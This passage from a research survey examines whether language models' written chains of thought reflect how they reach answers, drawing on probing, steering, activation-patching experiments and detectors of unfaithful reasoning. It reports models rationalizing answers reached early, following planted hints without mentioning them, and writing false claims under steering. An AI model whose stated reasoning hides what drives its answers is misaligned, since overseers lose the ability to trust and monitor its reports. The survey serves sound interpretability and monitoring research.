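If the text after an early answer has no effect on the final answer, a model should be able to skip it. Boppana and colleagues stopped each chain once the probe reached a chosen confidence level, then used the probe's prediction as the answer. With a 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. With an 80% threshold on GPQA Diamond, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. Elsewhere they report savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, presumably at other thresholds.

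So most of DeepSeek-R1's text on easy questions made little difference to how often it was right. But accuracy shows only the net effect of that text. If a model gets 100 questions right with its full reasoning and 97 right when it stops early, the later text may have corrected three wrong answers. Or it may have corrected eight wrong answers and replaced five right ones with wrong ones, changing 13 answers in total.

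The method also saves tokens mainly when the probe's confidence is high. It lets the model continue while the answer is still uncertain, when more text is most likely to help.

### Confident answers that change

Forced answering can show more precisely where an answer appears. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence and recorded how confident the model was in it. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary:

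i* = the sentence i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If confidence after successive sentences runs 0.25, 0.28, 0.31, 0.92, 0.94, 0.93, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where it jumps. Real chains often have one large jump like this. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition math problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

On average, the boundary came nearer the middle of the chain than the end, but its position depended heavily on the model. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than task difficulty, which seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues. The difference may arise because Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues would expect the most performed reasoning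 on those questions.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They tested this on hard math problems by changing some numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains and making the model answer again. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer 72% of the time. When they cut the chain at the boundary and changed half the numbers before it, the model kept its answer 27% of the time.

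The earlier text matters more, but changing the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the model also uses the later text when it answers. The comparison is uneven, because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were wrong, but had no intact text to use when the earlier numbers were wrong.

The model may also use later text to check its answer. Forced answering can miss the value of such a check, as can tests that change one step at a time. If the check confirms the answer, forced answers before and after it will match, so the check will seem to have no effect even if it would have corrected a mistake.

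Some later text overturns confident answers. In many chains, Scalena and colleagues found "mid-guesses", wrong turns where the model, if forced to stop, would have confidently given a different answer from its final one. An observer at that point might have concluded that the answer was settled and the rest would be for show. We can tell which confident answers were final only once the chain is finished. Boppana and colleagues' high-confidence group also relies on hindsight, since it includes only chains in which confidence never dropped.

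Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to recognize the final answer as the model wrote, without access to later text. On one set of questions, the probe flagged a commitment too early in 21% of Qwen3-14B's chains. On a set of logic puzzles, stopping GPT-OSS-20B when the probe flagged a commitment lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

Forcing also changes what it is supposed to measure. A model made to choose a letter must do so even if it would otherwise have kept working, and Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt pushes the model to commit. A student stopped halfway through an exam question can usually name a best guess, and it will often match their final answer. But a model, like the student, can have an answer available while still considering others. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) draws the same distinction, between whether an answer is available and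 whether it is stable, for models whose intermediate steps are not written out as text.

### What a probe may be detecting

A probe's confidence estimates how likely the model is to give a particular answer. For DeepSeek-R1, these estimates were well calibrated, so predictions made with 90% confidence matched the model's answer about 90% of the time. But a probe can predict an answer accurately before the model has decided on it. Similarly, someone who knows a juror's background might predict their vote before the trial opens, even though the juror is undecided and will listen to the evidence.

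Han and colleagues found that a probe for the model's final answer can score well by detecting only the next word. Just before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, and that option may also be the final answer.

One experiment separated the two possibilities with puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B considered several candidates. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the candidate it was about to name was right 97% of the time, while a probe trained to predict its final answer was right 22% of the time, when chance was 19%. Probes could read the final answer only as the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Their accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, and two tokens afterwards it was back to 39%.

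This doesn't explain away the early answers on MMLU, because the result was reversed when Han and colleagues used a probe like Boppana and colleagues' on Qwen3-8B and MMLU questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option named beat its baseline by 23. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above baseline. The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and choice of positions, and an attempt to find out which difference mattered failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. A probe should therefore pass this test in each new setting before anyone treats its prediction as the model's decision.

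Activations can also contain an option that the model has rejected. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints and kept the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. In two of the models, a probe on the activations at the end of the chain could identify the hinted option more than 86% of the time. It could identify that option even when the model had not followed the hint. This is unsurprising because the hint was still in the prompt, but it means a researcher can find "B" in the activations of a model that is about to answer C.

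In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, a probe recovered the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, at close to the chance rate in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. The model had access to the hint throughout, so failing to find information at one token doesn't mean the model has lost it.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

To show that a model uses the information a probe has found, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behavior changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) with five small models that had not been specially trained to reason. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contained an anachronism or whether a claim about sports was plausible.

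Cox and colleagues recorded the activations just before the reasoning began. They averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and took the difference as a direction:

w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

The alignment of a new question's activations with w predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in most cases. The exception was logical deduction, where the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on that task, which again suggests that the model reaches its answer early when it doesn't need written reasoning.

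They then *steered* the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding a random vector of the same length. Sometimes the model wrote a false claim that supported its new answer. One model normally gave a correct answer to a question about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw, but when steered toward "yes" it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

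These examples look like rationalization, but steering may have produced them in other ways. Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer, so they may have pushed the model directly toward writing "yes" or "no" without changing an earlier decision. Strong steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning in general. In a sample of 200 chains with reversed answers, a judge model classified 108 as both containing a false statement and failing to support their conclusion.

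The anachronism questions show most clearly that a model can change an answer it reached early. The models had an answer before they wrote anything (the AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model) and usually didn't need the reasoning to give it (replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 2% to 14% of the answers). Yet when Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed their answers 52% to 78% of the time. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model can give them up if it reads something that points to a different answer.

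In GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tried, the answer to the anachronism questions could again be decoded in advance, with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason may depend more on what they write. It is also possible that their steering method doesn't work well on this model.

Other reasoning models have been easier to steer, at least on a different kind of decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe could predict the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the reasoning began. Steering at the strongest setting reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and the direction. Steering with a vector from an unrelated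 true-or-false task reversed none.

One user asked to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward using a tool, it identified the same problem in its reasoning, added that the user might want the song played, and set the volume to 100.

The probe may have partly detected information in the prompt. Whether a model should call a tool depends largely on whether a suitable one is listed, so a probe could predict many decisions from the list alone. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases, but the model may have changed its decision in some of the others. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the model throughout the response, so their experiment has the same ambiguity as Cox and colleagues' experiment.

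Mirtaheri and Belkin also used a model's activations to predict, before any reasoning, whether it would switch to a hinted answer, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. They left steering for future work, so their result doesn't show that those activations cause the switch.

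## Replacing the internal states behind a written step

Activation patching changes a model's internal activations without changing the text. Researchers run the model on two slightly different questions, copy the activations at one written step from the second run into the first, and let the model continue. If the answer changes to the one the copied step implies, the model was using what that step contained. In the most direct test so far, the answer changed this way for about three-quarters of the steps a small model wrote.

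### A lookup puzzle with one changed fact

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used puzzles about invented words, so a model couldn't know the answers from training. Here is a small puzzle of the same kind:

- The friend of Dalo is Miruk.
- The owner of Miruk is Tesh.
- The owner of Vopin is Karb.

The question asks for the owner of Dalo's friend, and the model has to write out each lookup. It writes Miruk for step 1 and Tesh for step 2, then answers Tesh. To test whether it used step 1, a researcher would do the following:

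1. Change the first fact so that Dalo's friend is Vopin, and run the model again. It now writes Vopin, then Karb.
2. Save the activations at the word "Vopin" in step 1, at one layer of the model.
3. Go back to the original puzzle and put the saved activations in place of those at "Miruk", at the same layer.
4. Let the model write the rest.

| Run | Dalo's friend in the facts | Word on the page in step 1 | Activations at step 1 | Answer |
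|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Miruk | Miruk | Miruk | Tesh |
| Changed fact | Vopin | Vopin | Vopin | Karb |
| Patched | Miruk | Miruk | Vopin | Karb if the model uses step 1, Tesh if it doesn't |

The original facts include Vopin's owner, so the model can find Karb, but they don't link Karb to Dalo. The *load-bearing rate* is the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a similar score, the share of swaps in which a network gives the same output as a known algorithm.

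Patching can also show that a model isn't using information that a probe can read. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city. The model never writes the country's name. When Shalev Merin replaced the activations at the city's name with those for a city in another country, the answer changed to that country's capital 82% to 84% of the time. At the last word of the prompt, a simple probe could identify the country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 on, yet replacing the activations there had no effect on the answer through layer 20.

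### Why the answer has to match a prediction

Replacing the internal states behind a step can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the step's content. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions commonly push a network into internal states unlike its natural ones. To limit this, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends patching between similar prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, instead of adding random noise. The result is also easier to interpret, because patching between two prompts tests only what differs between them, which here is the landmark (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

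In some patching experiments, researchers don't predict a specific answer beforehand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied a half-billion-parameter model's activations from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. The output shifted toward what the model produced with reasoning. Activations from a different question also shifted the output in that direction, but less, so such a shift doesn't show that the model used the content of any particular step.

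Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran a similar experiment on grade-school math problems. Llama 3.1 8B got only 8.7% right when it had to answer directly. The researchers copied the activations at one word of its written reasoning into the direct-answer run, and repeated this for every word at about half the layers. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of these many attempts produced the correct answer.

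This shows that the activations contained something useful, but not that the model had used it in its original reasoning. Patches from verbs worked 42% of the time, and patches from the results of calculations only 19%. If the patches had worked by supplying a finished result, those from calculation results would probably have worked more often. Many of the patches may just have started the model reasoning.

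It also matters which output researchers try to predict. Han and colleagues took the activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate in a puzzle and used them to replace those from just before it named another. The next name changed to match the inserted activations 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the activations came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of the patched runs, compared with 0.3% of runs with no patch. Han and colleagues note that the change in the next name is close to expected, given what those activations have to contain.

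A correct prediction about the final answer can still mislead if the second run gave the same answer. In the Dalo puzzle, the model may have already computed "Karb" by the time it reached "Vopin", so the activations there would contain it. The patch would then carry over the answer, and the model would not need to look up Vopin's owner. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test can't rule this out.

In a stricter design, the predicted answer is one that neither run gives. In an example from *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), one run has an intermediate value of 2 and then adds 3. The other has an intermediate value of 12 and ends at 11. Moving the 12 into the first run should produce 15, while an answer of 11 would suggest that the model had copied the other run's result. When researchers tried this on a multimodal model, some answers changed, but not as the theory predicted.

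Shalev Merin used the stricter design on small sums that Qwen2.5-7B answered without writing any steps. Suppose b = 1 + 2 and a = 4 + b in one problem, and b = 1 + 4 and a = 2 + b in the other, so a is 7 in both. If the model takes b from the second problem and keeps the 4 from the first, it should answer 9.

Replacing the activations at the end of b's equation produced the predicted answer in 87% of 1,000 pairs. But the last symbol in that equation is one of the input digits, and replacing only the part of the activations that represents this digit produced it in 88%. The model may therefore have read a different digit and done the sum later. Shalev Merin also tested replacing the activations at all five positions between the equation and the start of the answer. This produced the predicted answer in no more than 0.3% of pairs, so the model doesn't seem to have carried b forward on its own.

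### Most written steps affected the answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane wrote 250 puzzles with two to six steps and kept the runs in which the model answered correctly in the required format. Qwen3-4B did so on 224 puzzles. The table shows how often its answer changed to the predicted one.

| What the researchers replaced | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
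| Activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Activations at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The written word itself | 88.2% |

The model always chose its most likely next word, so random variation in wording can't explain these changes. As a check, the researchers also inserted activations for a word from an unrelated puzzle. The model gave that word as its answer in 1% to 15% of cases, so it did not usually repeat whatever word they inserted.

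The 83% in the third row is meant as an upper limit, since patching a step should not work better than patching the fact behind it. Patching the steps reached about 93% of that limit. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane give 96%, which doesn't match their own figures.

The 76.9% includes some easy cases. Of the 1,000 steps in the 250 puzzles, 250 are final steps that already state the answer, like "Tesh" in step 2 of the example. Patching one of them tests only whether the model copies its last line.

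Shalev Merin found a similar rate for written arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B wrote an intermediate number and used it four tokens later to compute the final answer. Replacing only the part of the activations that represented the written number changed the final answer to match the replacement in 81% of pairs. Shalev Merin calls this result close to guaranteed, because the patch was at the number itself. The same caution applies to the puzzles, where the researchers patched the activations at the written name.

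### Why text edits score higher

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tested the same steps by changing the written word and letting the model continue. The text edits changed the answer as predicted 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did. In 111 cases only the text edit worked, and in 14 only the patch did. The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two-step puzzles compared with 6.6 points for six-step ones.

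They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its written steps, and that researchers should treat scores from these edits as upper bounds. As in the triangle problem, a model may follow an edited step even if it hadn't used the original. The gap on easy puzzles would also fit the finding that more of a model's written reasoning is for show on easy questions.

But patching probably misses some steps that the model does use. Because the puzzles contain only invented words, a model that solves one has almost certainly used the facts in the prompt. Patching those facts should therefore change nearly every answer, yet it changed only 83%. Patching may fail about as often at written steps, or roughly one time in six.

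The structure of a transformer suggests one reason. A patch at layer 8 changes the activations at that word from layer 8 upward. The layers below still hold the original word, and the model can read it from there as it writes the next step. In the Dalo puzzle, a model could still answer Tesh after the patch because it was reading "Miruk" from step 1 in those lower layers. The test would then wrongly count step 1 as unused. A text edit avoids this problem because it changes the word at every layer.

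The final steps might also explain why the gap was so wide on two-step puzzles. Half the steps in those puzzles are final, compared with a sixth in six-step puzzles. If the model copies its last line by reading the word from the lowest layers, patches at layer 8 would often miss it. Separate results for final and earlier steps would show whether this happened.

### How the results change with depth and model size

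For Qwen3-4B, patching worked 78.3% of the time at layer 4 and 76.9% at layer 8, but had no effect by layer 20 of 36. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the effect disappeared between layers 12 and 16 of 28. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that by then the model has already extracted the information it uses from the step. A patch that fails at a deep layer is therefore not evidence that the step had no effect on the model's output.

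Patches at very early layers are hard to interpret because the activations there mostly represent the word itself, so replacing them is close to editing the text. This is why Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane use layer 8 for their main result, but that choice only reduces the problem.

Which layers are useful to replace also depends on the task. In Shalev Merin's tests on sums done without written steps, the activations at the input digits kept affecting the answer until about layer 23 of 28. A researcher who tested only one layer could easily miss an effect.

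Qwen3-4B had a load-bearing rate between 75% and 79% at every puzzle length, while Qwen3-1.7B had a rate of 54.8% overall, which fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones. Qwen3-1.7B scored 67.6% overall on text edits and stayed 9 to 19 points above its patching score at each length.

Part of this fall is because final steps make up a smaller share of the steps in longer puzzles. But even if patching every final step had changed the answer, the rate for the other steps would still have dropped from about 37% to 16%.

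Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take the fall as a sign that the weaker model's steps become decorative as puzzles get harder. That would mean the model worked through a long series of lookups internally, which seems unlikely when it gave a correct, properly formatted answer to only 120 of the 250 puzzles. The model may instead have used the steps but failed the test, because to give the predicted answer it has to complete every remaining lookup correctly after the patch, and it often makes mistakes.

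Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that two models from one family can't establish a general effect of model size. The puzzles also differ from most reasoning because each step is a single name in a fixed format. In a proof or a plan, a step may have no clear alternative that implies a different answer, so researchers couldn't predict how replacing the internal states behind it should change the answer.

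### Comparing the result with other tests

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also wanted to know which steps matter, but they changed the text and patched no activations. They put an error in one step, removed everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell:

score = 100 × (margin with the original chain − margin with the altered chain) / |margin with the original chain|

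The margin is the gap between the model's raw output scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, adjusted so that models can be compared. The score is the percentage by which this margin shrinks when researchers damage the model's reasoning, so a fall from 4 to 1 gives a score of 75. On grade-school math, two models scored about 96 and Gemma-2-9B scored 61. On logic puzzles, Gemma scored −52, which means its margin grew when researchers damaged its reasoning. It still got 99% of those puzzles right.

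Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning on these puzzles was a rationalization. The negative score suggests that Gemma didn't need the text, but the altered chain was also shorter, so the score mixes the effect of the error with the effect of removing the later steps.

The paper also reports that steps stop mattering after a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. But in its detailed results, the step with the largest effect came anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through, and it fell within the 70% to 85% range in only three of nine combinations of model and task. For two models on the logic puzzles, the last step had the largest effect, so there could be no later decline.

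Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, did patch activations. They replaced those at the reasoning text with activations from a run without any reasoning, and measured how much the log-probability of a given answer fell. They then did the same at random positions outside the reasoning:

index = (fall from patching the reasoning − fall from patching random positions) / (sum of the two falls)

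Negative values count as zero. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5, but so do falls of 0.006 and 0.002, so a high index doesn't mean the reasoning had a large effect. There is also no predicted answer, so the index measures only disturbance.

Averaged over layers, the index was 0.0555 for Qwen3-1.7B and zero for Qwen3-4B, which reverses the order that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found. But this is weak evidence that the larger model's answers don't depend on its reasoning. The test used 20 yes-or-no questions, and the reasoning came from the dataset instead of the model. The prompt without reasoning was also much shorter, so most words in the reasoning had no matching word there to take replacement activations from. On another set of questions, the index was near zero almost throughout, but there the "reasoning" was only an instruction to think step by step.

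Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index doesn't necessarily mean the model bypassed the text. The model may have read the reasoning at an early layer and moved the information elsewhere, which would fit the finding that patches lost their effect at deeper layers in the lookup puzzles.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, predicted the answer, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did, but edited the text. They chose tasks in which a written structure fully determines the result. In one, a model marks a chemistry answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points. In another, it traces the variables in a short program and gives the output. They changed an entry in the structure and checked whether the model gave the result the edited version implied.

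| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a written lookup step: predicted answer | 54.8% | 76.9% |
| Patching supplied reasoning: index from 0 to 1 | 0.0555 | 0.0000 |
| Editing a marking list: implied score | 26% | 74% |
| Editing a program trace: implied output | 26% | 22% |

On the marking task, as on the lookup puzzles, the larger model uses its written steps more than the smaller one does. On program traces, the smaller model uses them slightly more. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, followed the edited marking list 83% of the time but the edited program trace only 17% of the time.

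Somov and colleagues suggest that a capable model can work out a program's output directly from the code, so it doesn't need the trace. A chemistry score is harder to reach without the list, because the model has to add up the points for each criterion. The effect of model size seems to depend on whether the larger model can solve the task another way. A model that ignores an edited trace may also be correcting an error, as with inserted mistakes. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the edited structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" did not improve its score on program traces.

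## How detectors score on labelled examples of reasoning

An auditor can't determine from an average over many chains of thought whether a particular chain is faithful. Several research groups have built detectors for individual chains and scored them on labelled examples. The best detectors do clearly better than chance, but nobody can check a chain's true label directly, so every score also depends on the method used to decide which chains were unfaithful.

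### Three sources of labels

In *human annotation*, experts read each chain for signs of rationalization. With *planted hints*, researchers label a chain when the model follows a hint without mentioning it. In *instructed rationalization*, researchers tell a model the answer, ask it to write convincing steps that lead there, and compare these chains with ones the model wrote while solving problems itself. The researchers know how the instructed chains were produced, but these chains may not resemble what a model writes when nobody asks it to rationalize.

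| Source of the label | What researchers know | What the label can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read the chain | Whether the text looks like a rationalization | Performed reasoning that reads well |
| Planted hint | The answer changed to the hinted one and the text doesn't mention the hint | Whether the written steps affected the answer |
| Instructed rationalization | The model had the answer before it started writing | Whether the model also worked the answer out as it wrote |

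In the triangle problem, for example, an expert who sees only the text has to give the same label whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out.

### How two experts labelled the chains

*FaithCoT-Bench* is the main source of human labels. It contains over 1,000 chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions come from LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), AQuA (algebra word problems) and HLE-Bio (the biomedical part of a very hard exam for AI systems).

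Two experts in language model reasoning separately labelled each chain as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. They then discussed the chains they disagreed on or felt unsure about, and checked each other's labels. They discarded any chain they couldn't agree on. Their final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the set. But they reached it after discussion, so it doesn't measure how often two people working alone would choose the same label.

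Annotators were told to ignore whether the answer was correct and judge whether the text reflected the model's internal reasoning. Since they couldn't observe that reasoning, they relied on visible signs. The most common sign was step skipping, where the text jumps to a conclusion. The second most common was arguing at length for the chosen option while neglecting the others.

Some of the published examples have debatable labels. In one, the question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it had never stood for anything. The experts labelled the reasoning unfaithful because the conclusion overturned earlier steps without explanation, but the conclusion seems to follow from the etymology. For another chain, the only recorded reason is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

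Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies here, because people who judge faithfulness from text are judging plausibility. Visible signs are still some evidence. If the text jumps from two facts to a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, the conclusion probably came from somewhere else. But a model might also switch conclusions for no good reason and write down exactly that, and the experts' rules would count this faithful record as unfaithful. In the unlearning experiment, people were also poor at guessing which steps mattered. The labels are best read as a record of which chains look like rationalizations to experts.

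### Eleven detectors on the same chains

The benchmark compares eleven methods, including random guessing. Five change something and check whether the answer changes. Three use the probabilities a model assigns to words. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is, answer tracing checks whether confidence in the answer grows from step to step, and information gain measures how much the question helps to predict the text. The last two are judge models, one that checks each step for errors and one that judges the whole chain.

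Each method's score is its F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful chains that it flags. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the table shows each method's average over the four sets of questions.

| Method | Two open models | Two closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 25 |
| Perplexity | 37 | Not available |
| Adding mistakes | 52 | 38 |
| Forced early answering | 45 | 37 |
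| Paraphrasing | 39 | 40 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 38 | 30 |
| Removing steps | 37 | 35 |
| Answer tracing | 47 | Not available |
| Information gain | 38 | Not available |
| Judge, step by step | 64 | 45 |
| Judge, whole chain | 72 | 52 |

The whole-chain judge did best, and several other methods were barely better than guessing. Adding mistakes worked best on algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before.

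The judge had an advantage because its prompt defines unfaithful reasoning in the same terms as the experts' instructions and, like the experts, it was given only the text. Its higher score may be partly due to using the same visible signs as the experts. The editing tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, which experts can't determine by reading it. The tests' low scores therefore don't show that they are worse at detecting performed reasoning.

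F1 falls when unfaithful chains are rarer, even if a detector is just as good at telling them from faithful ones. A detector that flags everything scores 57 when 40% of chains are unfaithful and 33 when 20% are. The experts found fewer unfaithful chains from the two closed models, and the F1 of random guessing fell from 40 to 25 on those models. The judges' lower scores there are therefore weak evidence for the conclusion in *FaithCoT-Bench* that more advanced models write more deceptively plausible chains. On the logic questions, the whole-chain judge agreed with the experts most on GPT-4o-mini, one of the closed models, with a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.30 to 0.47 on the other three models.

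### Detecting unfaithful reasoning or wrong answers

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (July 2026) analysed a later release of the same benchmark and found that simply flagging every wrong answer is hard to beat as a detector. Of the 1,303 labelled chains, 340 (26%) were unfaithful. The rule would catch the 233 of these (69%) that ended in a wrong answer, and would correctly leave 71% of the faithful chains unflagged. The average of the two rates is 70%, which for a yes-or-no signal is also the AUROC. On the 633 chains for which the researchers had every measurement, the AUROC was 0.696.

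This rule is useful only as a comparison, because anyone who has the answer key it requires has less need of a detector. A detector with a similar score may have learned only to recognize wrong answers, so the researchers also scored each method separately on right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs, and a figure below 0.5 means that a measure tended to rank the two kinds of example in the wrong order.

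| Signal | All chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Change in forced answers from step to step | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Number of steps that don't follow from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Judge model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

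The judge model scored each chain from 0 to 100 without seeing the answer key. It was the only method that clearly beat the wrong-answer rule, which scored 0.703 on the same full set of chains. It was also the only one that beat chance among wrong answers, where correctness can't help. The judge scored 0.679 on those, but this is partly a result of pooling the four models, since it scored between 0.60 and 0.66 on each model separately.

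The step-removal score ranked chains in the wrong order. Reversing it would give 0.651, but that means choosing the direction after seeing the labels. The order was also wrong on chains labelled by hints, where the score got 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. The faithful chains in that test all came from questions the model had answered correctly without a hint, so the model could probably have recovered from missing steps.

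The link between wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning may come partly from the annotation. The experts plausibly knew which answers were wrong, which may have led them to find more fault with the reasoning. The researchers point out that detectors still did worse on wrong answers with the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label, but the same experts provided that label, so it may be biased in the same way.

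The 69% also depends on which release of the benchmark is used. The benchmark's paper counted 389 unfaithful chains, of which 204 (52%) had wrong answers. With those counts, the wrong-answer rule would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Until late July 2026, the benchmark's documentation had the codes for right and wrong answers reversed, so anyone who followed it would have swapped the two groups.

### Whether constructed examples resemble annotated ones

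Expert labelling is slow and expensive, so it would help if researchers could train detectors on reasoning chains they had constructed themselves. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* tested this approach with simple probes trained on the activations at the end of each chain.

To test probes on instructed rationalization, the researchers gave seven models math problems. Each model either solved a problem or received the correct answer and had to justify it. Both kinds of chain ended in the right answer, and the probes' input excluded the instruction. The probes distinguished the two kinds better than chance in every model, with AUROCs up to 0.81 on new examples, but they did not transfer significantly to the annotated chains. The Llama probe averaged 0.431 across layers on wrong answers and 0.557 on right ones.

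The hint-based examples came from problems that a model had answered wrongly. The model was given each problem again with a hint toward the right answer, and its chain was kept if it switched to that answer and never referred to the hint. A Llama probe trained on these chains averaged 0.616 on the annotated chains with wrong answers, which was statistically significant. A probe trained only on the questions did not transfer, so the difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain the result. The Llama probe did not transfer significantly to chains with right answers.

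The corresponding Qwen probe did not transfer from math problems. One trained on logic questions reached 0.553 on wrong answers, but the test was exploratory and uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Hint-based examples therefore seem closer to the annotated ones than instructed examples do, but an AUROC of 0.616 is too low for a useful detector.

The Llama result is also strange, because the hint-based chains all end in right answers but resemble annotated chains that end in wrong ones. Nobody knows what the two have in common. The hint labels are also noisy. Llama solved 59% of the same problems when it tried them once more without a hint, so some answers that switched after a hint may have switched by chance.

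Probes trained directly on the annotated chains didn't give a general detector either. They worked on chains with wrong answers in Llama and on chains with right answers in Qwen, with AUROCs of about 0.7. In neither model did a probe trained on right-answer or wrong-answer chains transfer significantly to the other group. However, the groups were small, and Llama had only 26 unfaithful chains with right answers.

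### Following internal states through the chain

A simple probe usually uses activations from one layer. In October, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced VERITAS, a detector that tracks activations across many layers and from the beginning of a chain of thought to the end.

It uses a "Jacobian lens", which translates the activations at any layer into words the model is inclined to produce:

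word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and position. J describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The model uses W to convert final activations to a score for each word, and norm is its usual rescaling step.

VERITAS then works as follows:

1. Take questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain. Run each chain through an open model, divide it into five equal parts, and record the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
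2. For each layer and each part, subtract the average activations of the unfaithful chains from those of the faithful ones.
3. Use the lens to find the words whose directions are closest to this difference. Examples include "text", "provided" and "assess".
4. For a new chain, measure how closely the activations align with those words. Record where the alignment is strong, which words it involves, and whether it keeps changing in the same direction.
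5. Combine these measurements in a simple classifier.

Wang and colleagues ran every chain through each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the balanced accuracy on each part of *FaithCoT-Bench*, using the better of two simple probes in each case. The judges were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

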